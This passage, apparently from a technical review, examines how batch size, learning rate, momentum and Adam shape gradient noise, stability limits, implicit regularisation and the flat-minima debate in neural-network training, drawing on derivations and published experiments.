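This is the formula for one update with learning rate $k\epsilon$ at the same temperature. Keeping the temperature the same requires a batch $k$ times as large, which holds as many examples as the $k$ small batches together. So doubling both the learning rate and the batch size halves the number of updates in a pass but doesn't change the drift or the noise over the pass. This is the linear scaling rule. It applies to runs with the same number of passes, which also have the same effective training time if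 they share a temperature, because $\epsilon \times \text{updates} = \tau \times \text{examples processed}$.

The temperature is the coefficient $\epsilon/B$ from the counting argument in the last section. A blog post from the trading firm Jane Street describes it as a measure of how far one more example moves the weights.

The derivation needs four conditions:

- The gradients of different examples are independent draws.
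- Extremely large gradients are rare.
- The training set is much larger than the $k$ batches combined.
- The learning rate is far below the value at which training becomes unstable.

The batch can be small, because only the sum of the gradient noise over many updates has to be approximately Gaussian. Batch normalisation makes each example's gradient depend on the other examples in its batch, so the rule requires computing the normalisation statistics over groups of a fixed size, as in the Wide-ResNet runs.

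The derivation does not fully justify the term "temperature". If the noise were equally strong in every direction, the weights would eventually settle into the Boltzmann distribution, which describes matter at a fixed temperature. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) points out that this holds only in such special cases. The continuous description also requires $\epsilon/B$ to stay fixed as the steps shrink, as *Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent* (2025) stresses. If only the learning rate shrinks, the temperature goes to zero and the noise disappears.

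### Where the linear rule stops

Suppose the loss along some direction is $\tfrac12 h w^2$, with curvature $h$. Without noise, each update multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1-\epsilon h$. If $\epsilon h$ is between 1 and 2 the weight jumps past the minimum but still closes in on it. Above 2, every jump lands further away than the last. The steepest direction therefore sets a limit of

$$\epsilon_{\text{crit}} = \frac{2}{\lambda_{\max}}$$

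where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature. (Noise can make small batches unstable at an even lower rate, because the curvature measured on one batch varies.)

Suppose a loss has a largest curvature of 20, which limits the learning rate to 0.1, and a much flatter direction with curvature 0.5. Repeatedly doubling both the batch size and the learning rate, starting from 16 and 0.01, gives a rate of 0.16 at batch size 256, which diverges. The rate in the table is therefore capped at 0.08. The last column gives the fraction of the initial distance to the minimum that remains in the flat direction after 1,024 examples, ignoring noise.

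| Batch size | Learning rate | Temperature, relative to batch 16 | Updates | Distance remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.01 | 1 | 64 | 0.726 |
| 32 | 0.02 | 1 | 32 | 0.725 |
| 64 | 0.04 | 1 | 16 | 0.724 |
| 128 | 0.08 | 1 | 8 | 0.721 |
| 256 | 0.08 | 1/2 | 4 | 0.849 |
| 512 | 0.08 | 1/4 | 2 | 0.922 |
| 1,024 | 0.08 | 1/8 | 1 | 0.960 |

Up to batch 128, the runs make nearly identical progress. Above that, the larger batch makes less progress per example and has a lower temperature. An equal-update comparison gives the larger batch more updates than an equal-epoch comparison would, which makes up for the lost progress but doesn't raise the temperature.

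The rule starts to fray before the limit. In a direction with curvature $h$, the noise keeps the weight scattered around the minimum with a long-run variance of

$$\frac{\tau\sigma^2}{h\,(2-\epsilon h)}$$

When $\epsilon h$ is small, this depends only on the temperature. In the example's steepest direction, it is 1.11 times the small-rate value at a learning rate of 0.01 and 5 times the small-rate value at 0.08.

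### Two regimes, and what momentum does

Smith and colleagues call training "noise dominated" when the batch is small enough for the linear rule to work, and "curvature dominated" when the stability limit sets the learning rate. When they trained the 16-layer Wide-ResNet for 200 passes at every batch size, the best learning rate for SGD without momentum grew in proportion to the batch size up to about 512 and then stayed constant. Test accuracy stayed flat up to the same batch size and then fell.

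Momentum adds little in the noise-dominated regime, where a run with momentum behaves like one without it at the same effective learning rate, and the temperature is the effective learning rate divided by $B$. Momentum helps in the curvature-dominated regime because gradients along a steep direction keep changing sign and partly cancel in the running sum. On the quadratic loss above, momentum $m$ raises the highest stable effective learning rate by a factor of $(1+m)/(1-m)$, which is 19 for $m=0.9$.

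Momentum raised the batch size above which performance began to fall, by an amount that varied between networks. This threshold rose from about 8 with plain SGD to about 256 with momentum for the Wide-ResNet without batch normalisation, from 16 to 128 for the autoencoder, and from 64 to 128 for the LSTM. Both regimes appear in the results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, trained for 90 passes with one run per setting.

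| Batch size | Plain SGD: best effective rate | Plain SGD: test accuracy (%) | Momentum: best effective rate | Momentum: test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1 | 77.0 | 1 | 77.0 |
| 1,024 | 4 | 76.7 | 4 | 76.8 |
| 4,096 | 8 | 76.1 | 16 | 76.8 |

With momentum, the temperature is the same in all three rows and accuracy barely changes. Plain SGD has only half that temperature at batch 4,096, but its training loss is also higher, so this comparison can't separate the effect of less noise from that of slower fitting.

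In the equal-update experiments, where the larger batches did fit better, tuning didn't keep the temperature constant either. For the Wide-ResNet with batch normalisation, the best effective rate rose from 4 at batch 256 to 32 at batch 32,768. The batch grew 128-fold but the rate only eightfold, so the temperature fell by a factor of 16.

### The sweep from 50 to 6,400 passes

If noise only slowed training down, a longer run should use less noise. Suppose that after $n$ updates at learning rate $\epsilon$, the training loss is above its minimum by about $a/(\epsilon n) + b\epsilon$. The first term reflects the remaining distance to the minimum, and the second reflects the scatter due to noise. The best learning rate is then $\sqrt{a/(bn)}$. It would be about 11 times lower with 128 times as many updates.

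Smith and colleagues trained the 16-layer Wide-ResNet at batch 64 for between 50 and 6,400 passes, a 128-fold range. For each length, they looked for the learning rate that gave the lowest training loss and the one that gave the highest test accuracy. With batch normalisation, the best rate for training loss fell 16-fold from the shortest run to the longest, roughly as the formula suggests, while the best rate for test accuracy fell only twofold. Without batch normalisation, the best rate for test accuracy did not change.

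They infer that there is a best temperature for test accuracy, and that it hardly depends on how long the network trains. But their learning-rate schedule tied the final rate to the initial one, so they could not tell which part of training needs the high temperature. They then tuned the two rates separately. Above 400 passes through the training data, the best initial rate for test accuracy stayed constant, while the best final rate kept falling as training got longer. The best initial rate for test accuracy was higher than the one that minimised training loss, and the best final rate was lower.

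So the settings that generalise best start at a high temperature and finish at a low one. On this reading, noise early in training steers the network towards weights that do well on new data, and lowering the temperature later lets it settle there. This would explain why test error rises at very large batches, where no stable learning rate gives a high enough temperature early in training.

The sweep can't separate the effect of temperature from that of learning rate, because the batch size was 64 throughout, so learning rate and temperature rose and fell together. A high early learning rate might help for reasons unrelated to noise. The case for temperature rests on comparisons across batch sizes. Jane Street's post replots test accuracies from a 2017 study by Smith and Le, who trained at several learning rates and batch sizes. The curves peak at different batch sizes, but they fall on top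 of one another when plotted against $\epsilon/B$. The post leaves out the points at the highest learning rate, where the batches were too large for the rule to hold.

In the LSTM, the learning rate that gave the best test perplexity stayed within a factor of two across all run lengths, as in the Wide-ResNet. In the autoencoder, by contrast, the best rate for test error fell as runs got longer, while the best rate for training error stayed about the same. In an 800-pass run at the higher of two rates, test error had already started to rise by the first cut in the learning rate, after 400 passes. Smith and colleagues conclude that stopping early matters more for this network than gradient noise does.

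### The LSTM's square-root scaling

The LSTM also did not follow the linear rule. For the same number of passes through the data, its best learning rate grew as the square root of the batch size and then levelled off. Smith and colleagues suggest that this is because successive batches of text are not independent.

The learning rates from the LSTM's equal-update runs help to explain its test results, as long as we treat the temperature as approximate.

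| Batch size | Best effective learning rate | Temperature | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.4 | 0.088 | 88.06 |
| 32 | 2.0 | 0.063 | 82.50 |
| 64 | 2.8 | 0.044 | 81.67 |
| 128 | 5.6 | 0.044 | 86.04 |
| 256 | 5.6 | 0.022 | 92.19 |

From batch 64 to batch 128, test perplexity rose by more than four points with no fall in temperature. By the linear rule, the batch-128 run is equivalent to a batch-64 run of 80 passes instead of 40. When Smith and colleagues trained the LSTM at batch 64 for different lengths, its test perplexity began to rise after 56 passes. So longer effective training can explain this first step without any loss of noise. From batch 128 to 256, the learning rate stayed the same and the temperature halved, so lost noise could explain the second step.

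### Noise under Adam

Adam divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. When noise dominates the gradient, that size is about $\sigma/\sqrt B$, so the update is roughly

$$\Delta w \approx -\epsilon\,\frac{G + \sigma z/\sqrt B}{\sigma/\sqrt B} = -\epsilon\left(\frac{\sqrt B\,G}{\sigma} + z\right)$$

The kick in each update now has size $\epsilon$ at every batch size, and the drift is proportional to $\epsilon\sqrt B$. Over a fixed number of examples, the number of updates is proportional to $1/B$, so the total drift is proportional to $\epsilon/\sqrt B$ and the variance of the total kick is proportional to $\epsilon^2/B$. Both stay the same if $\epsilon/\sqrt B$ does, so a batch four times as large needs twice the learning rate.

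With the number of updates and the learning rate fixed, Adam's drift grows with the batch size, but SGD's does not. Each example's total pull on the weights rises as $\sqrt B$ under Adam and stays constant under SGD. A larger batch under Adam therefore fits the training set more strongly as well as less noisily. The drift stops growing once the noise is so small that the size of the gradient determines the denominator in Adam's update.

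Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025), in *Is your batch size the problem?*, give a formula for the whole range, using an optimiser that keeps only the sign of each gradient as a stand-in for Adam. Its average step is $\epsilon$ times

$$\mathrm{erf}\!\left(\sqrt{\frac B2}\,\frac{G}{\sigma}\right)$$

where erf, the error function, rises almost in a straight line from 0 and then flattens out at 1. For the weight used as an example earlier, with a true gradient of 1 and $\sigma = 8$, the average step is 0.38 of its maximum at batch 16, 0.68 at batch 64 and 0.95 at batch 256. Beyond that, a larger batch hardly speeds it up.

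Measurements of the best learning rate agree only loosely with the square-root rule:

- *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) found that the rule carried both the learning rate and the weight decay of AdamW from one batch size to another.
- In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), the best rate grew as the 0.56 power of the batch size.
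- *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* reports a rise of only about threefold from batch 1 to batch 1,024, where the rule gives 32-fold.

The spread may arise partly because no single exponent suits every direction. Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026), in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, analysed a noisy quadratic loss and found that the best exponent rises from about one half towards one as a direction's curvature increases relative to its noise. They then trained a language model with Muon, a newer optimiser, and enlarged the batch 16-fold partway through, raising the learning rate by the square-root rule. Its loss was then higher than that of a run that kept the small batch. Keeping small-batch updates in only the 768 steepest of about 85 million directions removed 35% to 59.5% of the gap, while keeping them in 768 random directions removed at most 3%.

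Adam's square-root rule changes how we should read Min's sweep over repeated text. Between batch 64 and batch 512 the best learning rate doubled, so $\epsilon/B$ fell fourfold but $\epsilon/\sqrt B$ fell by only about 30%, less than one step on Min's grid of learning rates. If the rule held there, the batch of 512 overfitted with nearly as much noise as the batch of 64. Either lower noise was not the main cause of the overfitting, or the rule no longer held at that batch size.

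Clipping can also produce a square-root rule, because shortening a long, noisy gradient to a fixed length has much the same effect as dividing it by its typical size. The LSTM runs clipped gradients at a length of 5, which may be another reason for their square-root scaling if clipping happened often.

### The gap between Adam and SGD

Transformers usually train much better with Adam than with SGD, but the size of the gap depends on the batch size. Srećković and colleagues trained a language model with 160 million weights on 1.3 billion tokens, tuning the learning rate and momentum of both optimisers. SGD nearly matched Adam at a batch of 64 sequences and fell far behind at 1,024. When they fixed the number of updates instead, SGD kept improving with longer training, and with small batches it eventually beat Adam. It also beat Adam in a model with a billion weights, trained on batches of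 16 sequences for 850,000 updates.

Srećković and colleagues estimate that SGD's critical batch size, beyond which larger batches stop reducing the number of updates needed, is close to 1 in these models. We would expect this if the loss of a transformer has a few very steep directions that keep SGD near its stability limit even at small batch sizes. Their large-batch SGD runs diverged without gradient clipping, which is consistent with this explanation.

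Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, found the same shift from SGD to Adam in networks for text, images, DNA and molecules. The batch size at which it happened depended on the data and the architecture. However, on DNA, Adam led even at batch 1, and for ResNet-50 on a large image collection, SGD still led at batch 65,536.

They also compared reused text with fresh text, using a transformer with 50 million weights and batches of 1,024 sequences of 256 tokens. In one setup, the model made 80 passes over 10 million tokens of TinyStories, a set of simple synthetic stories. In the other, it made a single pass over a billion tokens of web text. Both amount to between 3,000 and 4,000 updates. In each case they first trained with Adam at a constant learning rate, then continued from several checkpoints with either Adam or SGD while lowering the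 rate to zero.

On the web text, SGD stayed behind Adam. On TinyStories, both optimisers brought the training loss close to zero, though SGD took longer. The network had five weights for every token, so it could memorise the stories despite SGD's disadvantage at large batches. The stability limit therefore doesn't stop a large batch from fitting almost all of a small, repeated training set. The runs compared only training loss, at a single batch size, so they don't show whether the close fit raised either optimiser's test loss.

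### Critical batch size and the turn in test error

The critical batch size is a measure of training speed. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, derived it by asking how much one update can lower the loss if the learning rate is the best for that batch. On a locally quadratic loss, both the best learning rate and the improvement are the following fraction of their noise-free maximum:

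$$\frac{1}{1 + B_{\text{noise}}/B}$$

The noise scale $B_{\text{noise}}$ is roughly the variance of single-example gradients divided by the squared size of the true gradient. For the weight with a gradient of 1 and $\sigma = 8$, it is 64. A batch of 16 then gives 20% of the maximum improvement, a batch of 64 gives 50%, and a batch of 256 gives 80%. Doubling the batch nearly doubles the progress per update when the batch is far below the noise scale, but adds little when it is far above.

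McCandlish and colleagues define the critical batch size as the one at which training needs twice as many examples as with very small batches and twice as many updates as with very large ones. It ranged from about 20 for an image autoencoder to more than 10 million for a system that played the video game Dota. The noise scale predicted it to within an order of magnitude.

Later measurements found that the noise scale can be a poor estimate of the critical batch size. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, started short runs at different batch sizes from checkpoints of two language models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. In both, the critical batch size started near zero and levelled off at about 4,096 documents, and the noise scale underestimated it by several orders of magnitude. Aach, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenGNS*, found in 433 training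 runs that the noise scale tends to be too low for models that generate text or images and too high for image classifiers.

None of this concerns performance on new data, which McCandlish and colleagues list among the things their argument leaves out. Their noise scale doesn't depend on the size of the training set, but the batch size at which test error starts to rise does seem to. In Min's sweep, the best batch was 64 sequences for a billion repeated tokens, and larger for a larger pool of text. Merrill and colleagues' figure of 4,096 documents is for a model of similar size and documents of the same length, 4,096 tokens, but for mostly fresh text and much later in training. A batch can therefore be far below the critical size and computationally efficient, yet still too large for a small training set that the model sees many times.

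The two sizes are still linked because larger batches stop saving updates and the temperature starts to fall at the same point, the stability limit. Whether test error then rises depends on how much the network benefits from noise. In the autoencoder's equal-update runs, the best effective learning rate was 0.08 at every batch size from 64 to 4,096. The temperature therefore fell 64-fold, but test error rose only slightly.

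## Which solutions noisy updates favour

In least squares, small-batch noise scatters the weights around the full-batch path, and this scatter can only raise the average test loss. If noise helps a neural network generalise, it has to shift the path towards better weights. One explanation is that finite learning rates add a hidden penalty to the loss. Another is that noisy updates can't settle where the loss curves steeply, so training ends in a flatter region. Both explanations assume that weights in flatter or smoother regions of the loss predict better on new data, and researchers dispute that.

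### A hidden penalty on batch gradients

Two of the researchers who ran the equal-update experiments worked out the hidden penalty a year later. In *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021) asked where one pass of SGD ends on average over all possible batch orders.

A pass with only two batches shows the idea. Let their gradients at the starting weights be $g_1$ and $g_2$, and their Hessians $H_1$ and $H_2$. The first update moves the weights by $-\epsilon g_1$, which changes the second batch's gradient to about $g_2-\epsilon H_2 g_1$. The two updates together move the weights by

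$$-\epsilon(g_1+g_2)+\epsilon^2 H_2 g_1$$

In the opposite order, the last term is $\epsilon^2 H_1 g_2$. The average of the two is

$$\tfrac{\epsilon^2}{2}(H_2g_1+H_1g_2)=\tfrac{\epsilon^2}{2}\nabla(g_1\cdot g_2)$$

so the weights drift towards places where the two gradients point in similar directions. Two full-batch updates with the same learning rate have a similar term, $\tfrac{\epsilon^2}{2}\nabla\|G\|^2$, where $G$ is the average of $g_1$ and $g_2$. The difference between the small-batch and the full-batch result is

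$$-\tfrac{\epsilon^2}{8}\nabla\|g_1-g_2\|^2$$

After the same number of updates, the small-batch run has therefore moved, on average, slightly further towards weights where the batches agree.

For a pass of $M=N/B$ batches with gradients $g_1,\dots,g_M$, the same expansion gives

$$\mathbb{E}[w_M]\approx w_0-M\epsilon G+\frac{M^2\epsilon^2}{4}\nabla\Big(\|G\|^2-\frac{1}{M^2}\sum_k\|g_k\|^2\Big)$$

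Gradient flow, which follows the loss downhill in infinitely small steps, would reach $w_0-M\epsilon G+\tfrac{M^2\epsilon^2}{4}\nabla\|G\|^2$ in the same effective training time. The remaining term is the effect of finite steps. Spread over the pass, it is the same as following the gradient flow of a modified loss,

$$\tilde L(w)=L(w)+\frac{\epsilon}{4}\cdot\frac1M\sum_k\|g_k(w)\|^2$$

The penalty is a quarter of the learning rate times the mean squared length of the batch gradients. Averaged over random ways of dividing the examples into batches, it splits into two parts:

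$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde L]=L+\frac{\epsilon}{4}\|G\|^2+\frac{N-B}{N-1}\cdot\frac{\epsilon}{4B}\,\Gamma$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the average squared distance between a single example's gradient and the full gradient. Full-batch descent has only the full-gradient part, $\tfrac{\epsilon}{4}\|G\|^2$. The spread part depends on how much gradients differ between examples, and it shrinks as the batch grows.

The example weight from earlier has a full gradient of 1 and a standard deviation of 8 across examples, so $\Gamma=64$. With 50,000 training examples and a fixed learning rate, the two parts are as follows, in units of $\epsilon/4$.

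| Batch size | Full-gradient part | Spread part | Spread part relative to batch 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 0.999 | 1 |
| 256 | 1 | 0.249 | 1/4 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 0.061 | 1/16 |
| 4,096 | 1 | 0.014 | 1/70 |

Raising the batch size from 64 to 4,096 shrinks the spread part about 70-fold. A factor of 64 comes from $1/B$, and the rest comes from the correction for drawing examples without replacement. The whole penalty only halves in this example, because the full-gradient part stays the same. If the full gradient is small compared with the differences between the examples' gradients, the whole penalty falls almost as fast as the spread part.

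A higher learning rate can restore the spread part until training becomes unstable. If the formula carries over to momentum, with the effective rate in place of $\epsilon$, the spread part fell about 46-fold from batch 256 to batch 32,768 in the equal-update Wide-ResNet runs, so tuning didn't restore it.

### Limits of the derivation

The spread part depends on using each example exactly once per pass. If the program instead drew each of the two batches independently, the same batch could come up twice, and the average of the second-order term over all four possible pairs would be $\epsilon^2HG$, where $H$ is the average Hessian. This is exactly the full-batch term. The proof for least squares assumed independent draws. Shuffled passes are the exception to it, and the hidden penalty comes from them. With independent draws, noise can still shift the average path, but only through changes in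 the curvature, as in the $w^4/4$ example.

The expansion also assumes that $M\epsilon$, the learning rate times the number of updates in a pass, is small. Smith, Dherin and colleagues call this an extreme approximation. In their main experiment, with batches of 32 from 50,000 images, a pass takes about 1,560 updates. $M\epsilon$ was therefore about 3 at the lowest learning rate used with the penalty, about 0.002, and about 24 at the best rate for ordinary training. The derivation also breaks down near the stability limit, where the weights oscillate. So the evidence for the penalty in real networks is mostly experimental.

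### Adding the penalty explicitly

If the hidden penalty explains why higher learning rates generalise better, adding it to the loss should give a low learning rate the same benefit. Smith, Dherin and colleagues tested this on a small Wide-ResNet without batch normalisation, trained on CIFAR-10 for 6,400 passes with batches of 32 and a constant learning rate. All runs therefore had the same number of updates.

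Without the explicit penalty, a learning rate of $2^{-6}$ gave the best test accuracy. The best rate for training accuracy was 16 times lower. The researchers then fixed the learning rate at $2^{-9}$ and added the penalty with a coefficient $\lambda$ in place of $\epsilon$. Test accuracy rose, and the best coefficient was also $2^{-6}$. With the penalty at that strength, one learning rate, $2^{-8}$, was best for both training and test accuracy, so higher rates no longer had a separate benefit for test accuracy. (Geiping and colleagues later put a gradient penalty to use in full-batch training.)

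Two further comparisons varied the batch size. In the first, every run made 6,400 passes through the images, and batches with the same ratio $\epsilon/B$ reached similar test accuracy as long as they weren't too large. In the second, every run used a learning rate of $2^{-9}$ and 10 million updates. Runs with the same ratio $\lambda/B$ reached similar accuracy, even though larger batches meant more passes. The penalty therefore had to grow in proportion to the batch size to keep the same benefit at equal updates, as the formula predicts, but very large batches took too much compute to test.

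The researchers also tested whether temperature alone could explain the benefit. They made $n$ updates in a row on each batch, each with a learning rate of $\epsilon/n$. To first order, this moves the weights as far as one ordinary update, with the same noise. The temperature is therefore unchanged, but the hidden penalty is $n$ times weaker.

In a larger Wide-ResNet trained for 400 passes with batches of 32, the best test accuracy fell from 93.5% with $n = 1$ update per batch to 88.8% with $n = 16$. The $n = 16$ runs made 16 times as many updates, but results were similar when the researchers held the number of updates equal and when they tuned the training length separately for each $n$. This is good evidence that the temperature $\epsilon/B$ is an incomplete explanation, and that something about large individual steps matters too. But repeating updates lowers the highest stable learning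 rate, so the experiment is also consistent with an explanation based on stability.

### The edge of stability

For a given learning rate $\epsilon$, stability requires the largest curvature, called the sharpness, to stay below $2/\epsilon$. In a neural network the sharpness changes as the weights move, and training tends to raise it to this limit, as Cohen and colleagues documented for full-batch descent in 2021. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024) write in *Edge of Stochastic Stability* that the sharpness rises early in training until it reaches about $2/\epsilon$, then hovers there while the loss keeps falling unevenly. This regime is called the edge of stability.

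The sharpness stops rising because the oscillation it causes pushes it back down. Let $x$ be the distance of the weights from their smooth path, along the steepest direction, and let $y$ be the amount by which the sharpness exceeds $2/\epsilon$. With a noise-free gradient, each update gives roughly

$$x\leftarrow-(1+\epsilon y)\,x,\qquad y\leftarrow y+\epsilon\Big(p-\frac{q}{2}x^2\Big)$$

where $p$ is the rate at which descent raises the sharpness, and $q$ measures how strongly the oscillation lowers it. When $y$ is positive, the weights jump back and forth across the valley in growing steps. Once $x^2$ exceeds $2p/q$, the sharpness falls until the oscillation dies down and the sharpness can rise again.

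Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, added batch noise to this picture. Each update now gives $x$ a random kick of variance $\epsilon^2s^2$, where $s^2$ is the variance of the batch gradient along the steepest direction. For $y$ to be steady on average, the mean of $x^2$ must still be $2p/q$. The kicks supply some of that oscillation, so the rest of the dynamics must shrink it slightly:

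$$(1+\epsilon y)^2\,\frac{2p}{q}+\epsilon^2s^2=\frac{2p}{q}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad y\approx-\frac{\epsilon q s^2}{4p}$$

The sharpness therefore settles below $2/\epsilon$. At a fixed learning rate, the gap is proportional to $1/B$ if $p$ and $q$ don't change with $B$.

### Curvature along the batch gradient

Andreyev and Beneventano looked for the quantity that settles at the limit when batches are small. One update changes the loss on its own batch by about

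$$-\epsilon\|g_B\|^2+\frac{\epsilon^2}{2}\,g_B^{\top}H_B\,g_B$$

where $g_B$ and $H_B$ are the gradient and Hessian of that batch's loss. The update lowers this loss only if the curvature along its own gradient, $g_B^{\top}H_Bg_B/\|g_B\|^2$, is below $2/\epsilon$. Batch sharpness is the average of this curvature over batches, weighted by the squared length of the gradient.

A loss with two examples shows why batch sharpness can be higher than ordinary sharpness. Suppose the examples' losses are $\tfrac h2w_1^2$ and $\tfrac h2w_2^2$. The average loss has curvature $h/2$ in every direction, but each example's gradient points along the direction where its own curvature is $h$. Full-batch descent is stable until $h$ reaches $4/\epsilon$, while updates on single examples become unstable at $2/\epsilon$. Single-example updates therefore limit the ordinary sharpness here to $1/\epsilon$, half the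 full-batch limit.

The researchers trained fully connected, convolutional and residual networks on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images, with squared error and constant learning rates. Batch sharpness rose to about $2/\epsilon$ and stayed there for every network and batch size. Ordinary sharpness levelled off at a lower value, which was lower still for smaller batches. The researchers compared the levels at which sharpness settled, rather than comparing runs after equal numbers of updates or passes through the data. To check that the plateau was a stability limit, they changed the settings partway through a run. Raising the learning rate or shrinking the batch made the loss spike, after which training settled again with lower sharpness. Enlarging the batch let the sharpness rise again.

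Adding Gaussian noise to the full-batch gradient did not keep the sharpness low, whether the noise was uniform across weights or matched to the variance of each weight's batch noise. Randomly reweighting the examples did, because it also varies the curvature from update to update. This fits the earlier large-batch results for the same two kinds of noise.

### The size of the gap

The measured gap in sharpness between small-batch and full-batch training can be small. Liao and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 units on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, with squared error and a learning rate of 0.01, so the stability limit was 200. Sharpness settled at 207.8 for the full batch, 207.4 for batches of 1,000 and 190.8 for batches of 50, about 8% below the full-batch value. The gap was much larger in a convolutional network, where sharpness was 131 at batch 50 and about 202 for the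 full batch. Like Andreyev and Beneventano, they compared settled levels, averaged over the last 20 measurements, rather than runs matched for updates or passes through the data.

Full-batch sharpness settles near $2/\epsilon$, so a full-batch run of the first network could reach a sharpness of 190.8 by raising its learning rate about 9%. Tuning can therefore easily remove the extra sharpness caused by losing batch noise in that network. The convolutional network would need a learning rate about 54% higher.

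The theory fits these results only in part. The gap shrank in inverse proportion to the 1.27 power of the batch size, a little faster than predicted. When the learning rate rose from 0.005 to 0.02 at batch 200, the gap fell from 4.3 to 2.3, whereas the formula gives a larger gap if the curvature constants stay fixed. Liao and colleagues attribute this to changes in those constants. They also couldn't check the predicted size of the gap, because their measurements of $p$ along the oscillating path were often negative. At batch 100, batch sharpness was about 183, which is close to the limit but below the ordinary sharpness of about 200. Andreyev and Beneventano found batch sharpness to be the larger of the two.

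Switching to cross-entropy changes the results more. With that loss, the convolutional network's sharpness peaked at around 95 and fell to between 14 and 18 after 15,000 updates, at every batch size and for the full batch. The network fitted its small training set quickly, and its sharpness fell along with the loss. But in the equal-update runs, large batches did the most harm to the LSTM and the image classifiers, which trained on cross-entropy, and very little to the autoencoder, which trained on squared error. The stability account is therefore best supported for squared error, where large batches mattered least, although the LSTM and the classifiers had far more data than these test networks.

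Momentum makes the batch size matter much more. Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found that with momentum $m$, batch sharpness settles near

$$\frac{2(1-m)}{\epsilon}\ \text{for small batches},\qquad\frac{2(1+m)}{\epsilon}\ \text{for large ones}$$

At $m=0.9$ and a learning rate of 0.005, these levels are 40 for small batches and 760 for large ones. Momentum raises the stability limit on a quadratic loss by the same factor of 19. The small-batch level is 2 divided by the effective learning rate, so batch noise removes that benefit of momentum. Small batches in these experiments had at most 16 of the 8,000 images, and the transition above that size was broad. The researchers again compared settled levels and used squared error. If the result extends to the networks of Smith, Elsen and De, who used a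 momentum of 0.9, the limit on curvature could have loosened considerably as their batches grew.

### Keskar and colleagues on flat and sharp minima

These results explain why noisy updates end in flatter places, but Andreyev and Beneventano leave open whether flatness improves performance. The claim that it does has a long history. In 2016, Keskar and colleagues reported in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* that large batches end in sharp minima and do worse on new data, while small batches end in flat ones. They trained each run until the loss stopped improving, so the large-batch and small-batch runs did not have equal numbers of updates or passes through the data. The objection to the shared learning rate applies to the sharpness results as well as the test results.

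There are two arguments for why flatness might help. First, suppose the loss on new data has the same shape as the training loss but its minimum lies a distance $d$ away, in a direction with curvature $h$. The trained network's test loss is then $\tfrac12hd^2$ above its minimum, and this excess is smaller when $h$ is small. Second, the weights at a flat minimum can be stored less precisely without losing accuracy, so they take fewer bits to describe.

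Johannsen (2026) measured sharpness and accuracy in a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 in *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks*. The learning rate increased with batch size, from 0.005 at batch 32 to 0.08 at batch 1,024, and every run made the same number of passes over the training data.

| Batch size | Largest curvature | Test accuracy (%) | Rise in training loss after small random changes to the weights |
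|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.19 | 85.78 | 158% |
| 1,024 | 2.24 | 84.17 | 1,932% |

The smaller batch gave a flatter minimum and better accuracy, as Keskar and colleagues would expect, but it also got 32 times as many updates. If the network trained on cross-entropy, as classifiers usually do, more updates would bring the training loss closer to zero and reduce the curvature even if noise had no effect. The experiment therefore shows that flatness and accuracy occurred together, but not that batch noise caused either.

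### Rescaling the weights

*Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) summarises a more basic objection, raised by Dinh and colleagues in 2017, that networks computing exactly the same function can have very different curvature. For example, suppose a model predicts $w_1w_2x$ and is trained on one example with input 1 and target 1, using half the squared error. At any weights with $w_1w_2=1$, the loss is zero and the largest curvature is $w_1^2+w_2^2$. With both weights equal to 1, the curvature is 2. With weights of 10 and 0.1, it is 100.01, yet the two models make the same prediction for every input. Networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through, can be rescaled in the same way, by multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number and dividing the next layer's by it.

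Two networks that make identical predictions have the same test error even if their sharpness differs, so sharpness alone can't determine test error. Johannsen suggests that batch normalisation partly solves this problem by limiting the scale of the weights, but it also adds another way to change sharpness without changing predictions. Multiplying the weights that feed a normalised layer by 10 leaves the output unchanged and divides the curvature of the loss with respect to those weights by 100.

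The objection doesn't undermine the stability results, because an optimiser's path depends on the scale of the weights. At a learning rate of 0.1, the curvature limit is 20, so gradient descent can stay at weights of (1, 1) but not at (10, 0.1), which have the same product. In the two-weight model, the smallest curvature of any solution with product $k$ is $2|k|$, reached when the weights are equal in size. This minimum depends only on the function, so a stability limit rules out functions whose minimum curvature is above the limit. That could affect test error even though the sharpness of one particular set of weights doesn't determine it.

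*Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), a review, similarly concludes that the training dynamics support the case for flat minima, though it calls the link between flatness and generalisation subtle because of the rescaling problem. It argues that SGD's noise is strongest in steep directions, which helps the weights escape sharp minima.

### Measures that allow for rescaling

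*Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima* (Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta, 2026) tries to fix the measure by dividing the curvature by the Fisher information, which describes how much the network's predicted probabilities change as the weights move. Rescaling changes both by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. The researchers trained a fully connected network on MNIST for 20 passes and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 30 passes, with a learning rate of 0.01 at every batch size.

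| Images | Batch size | Fisher-based sharpness | Plain sharpness | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 32 | 388 | 0.8 | 98.5 |
| MNIST | 128 | 12,285 | 24.6 | 98.1 |
| MNIST | 512 | 71,656 | 143.7 | 97.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 | 128,412 | 299 | 77.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 386,247 | 826 | 80.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 | 802,797 | 1,659 | 76.6 |

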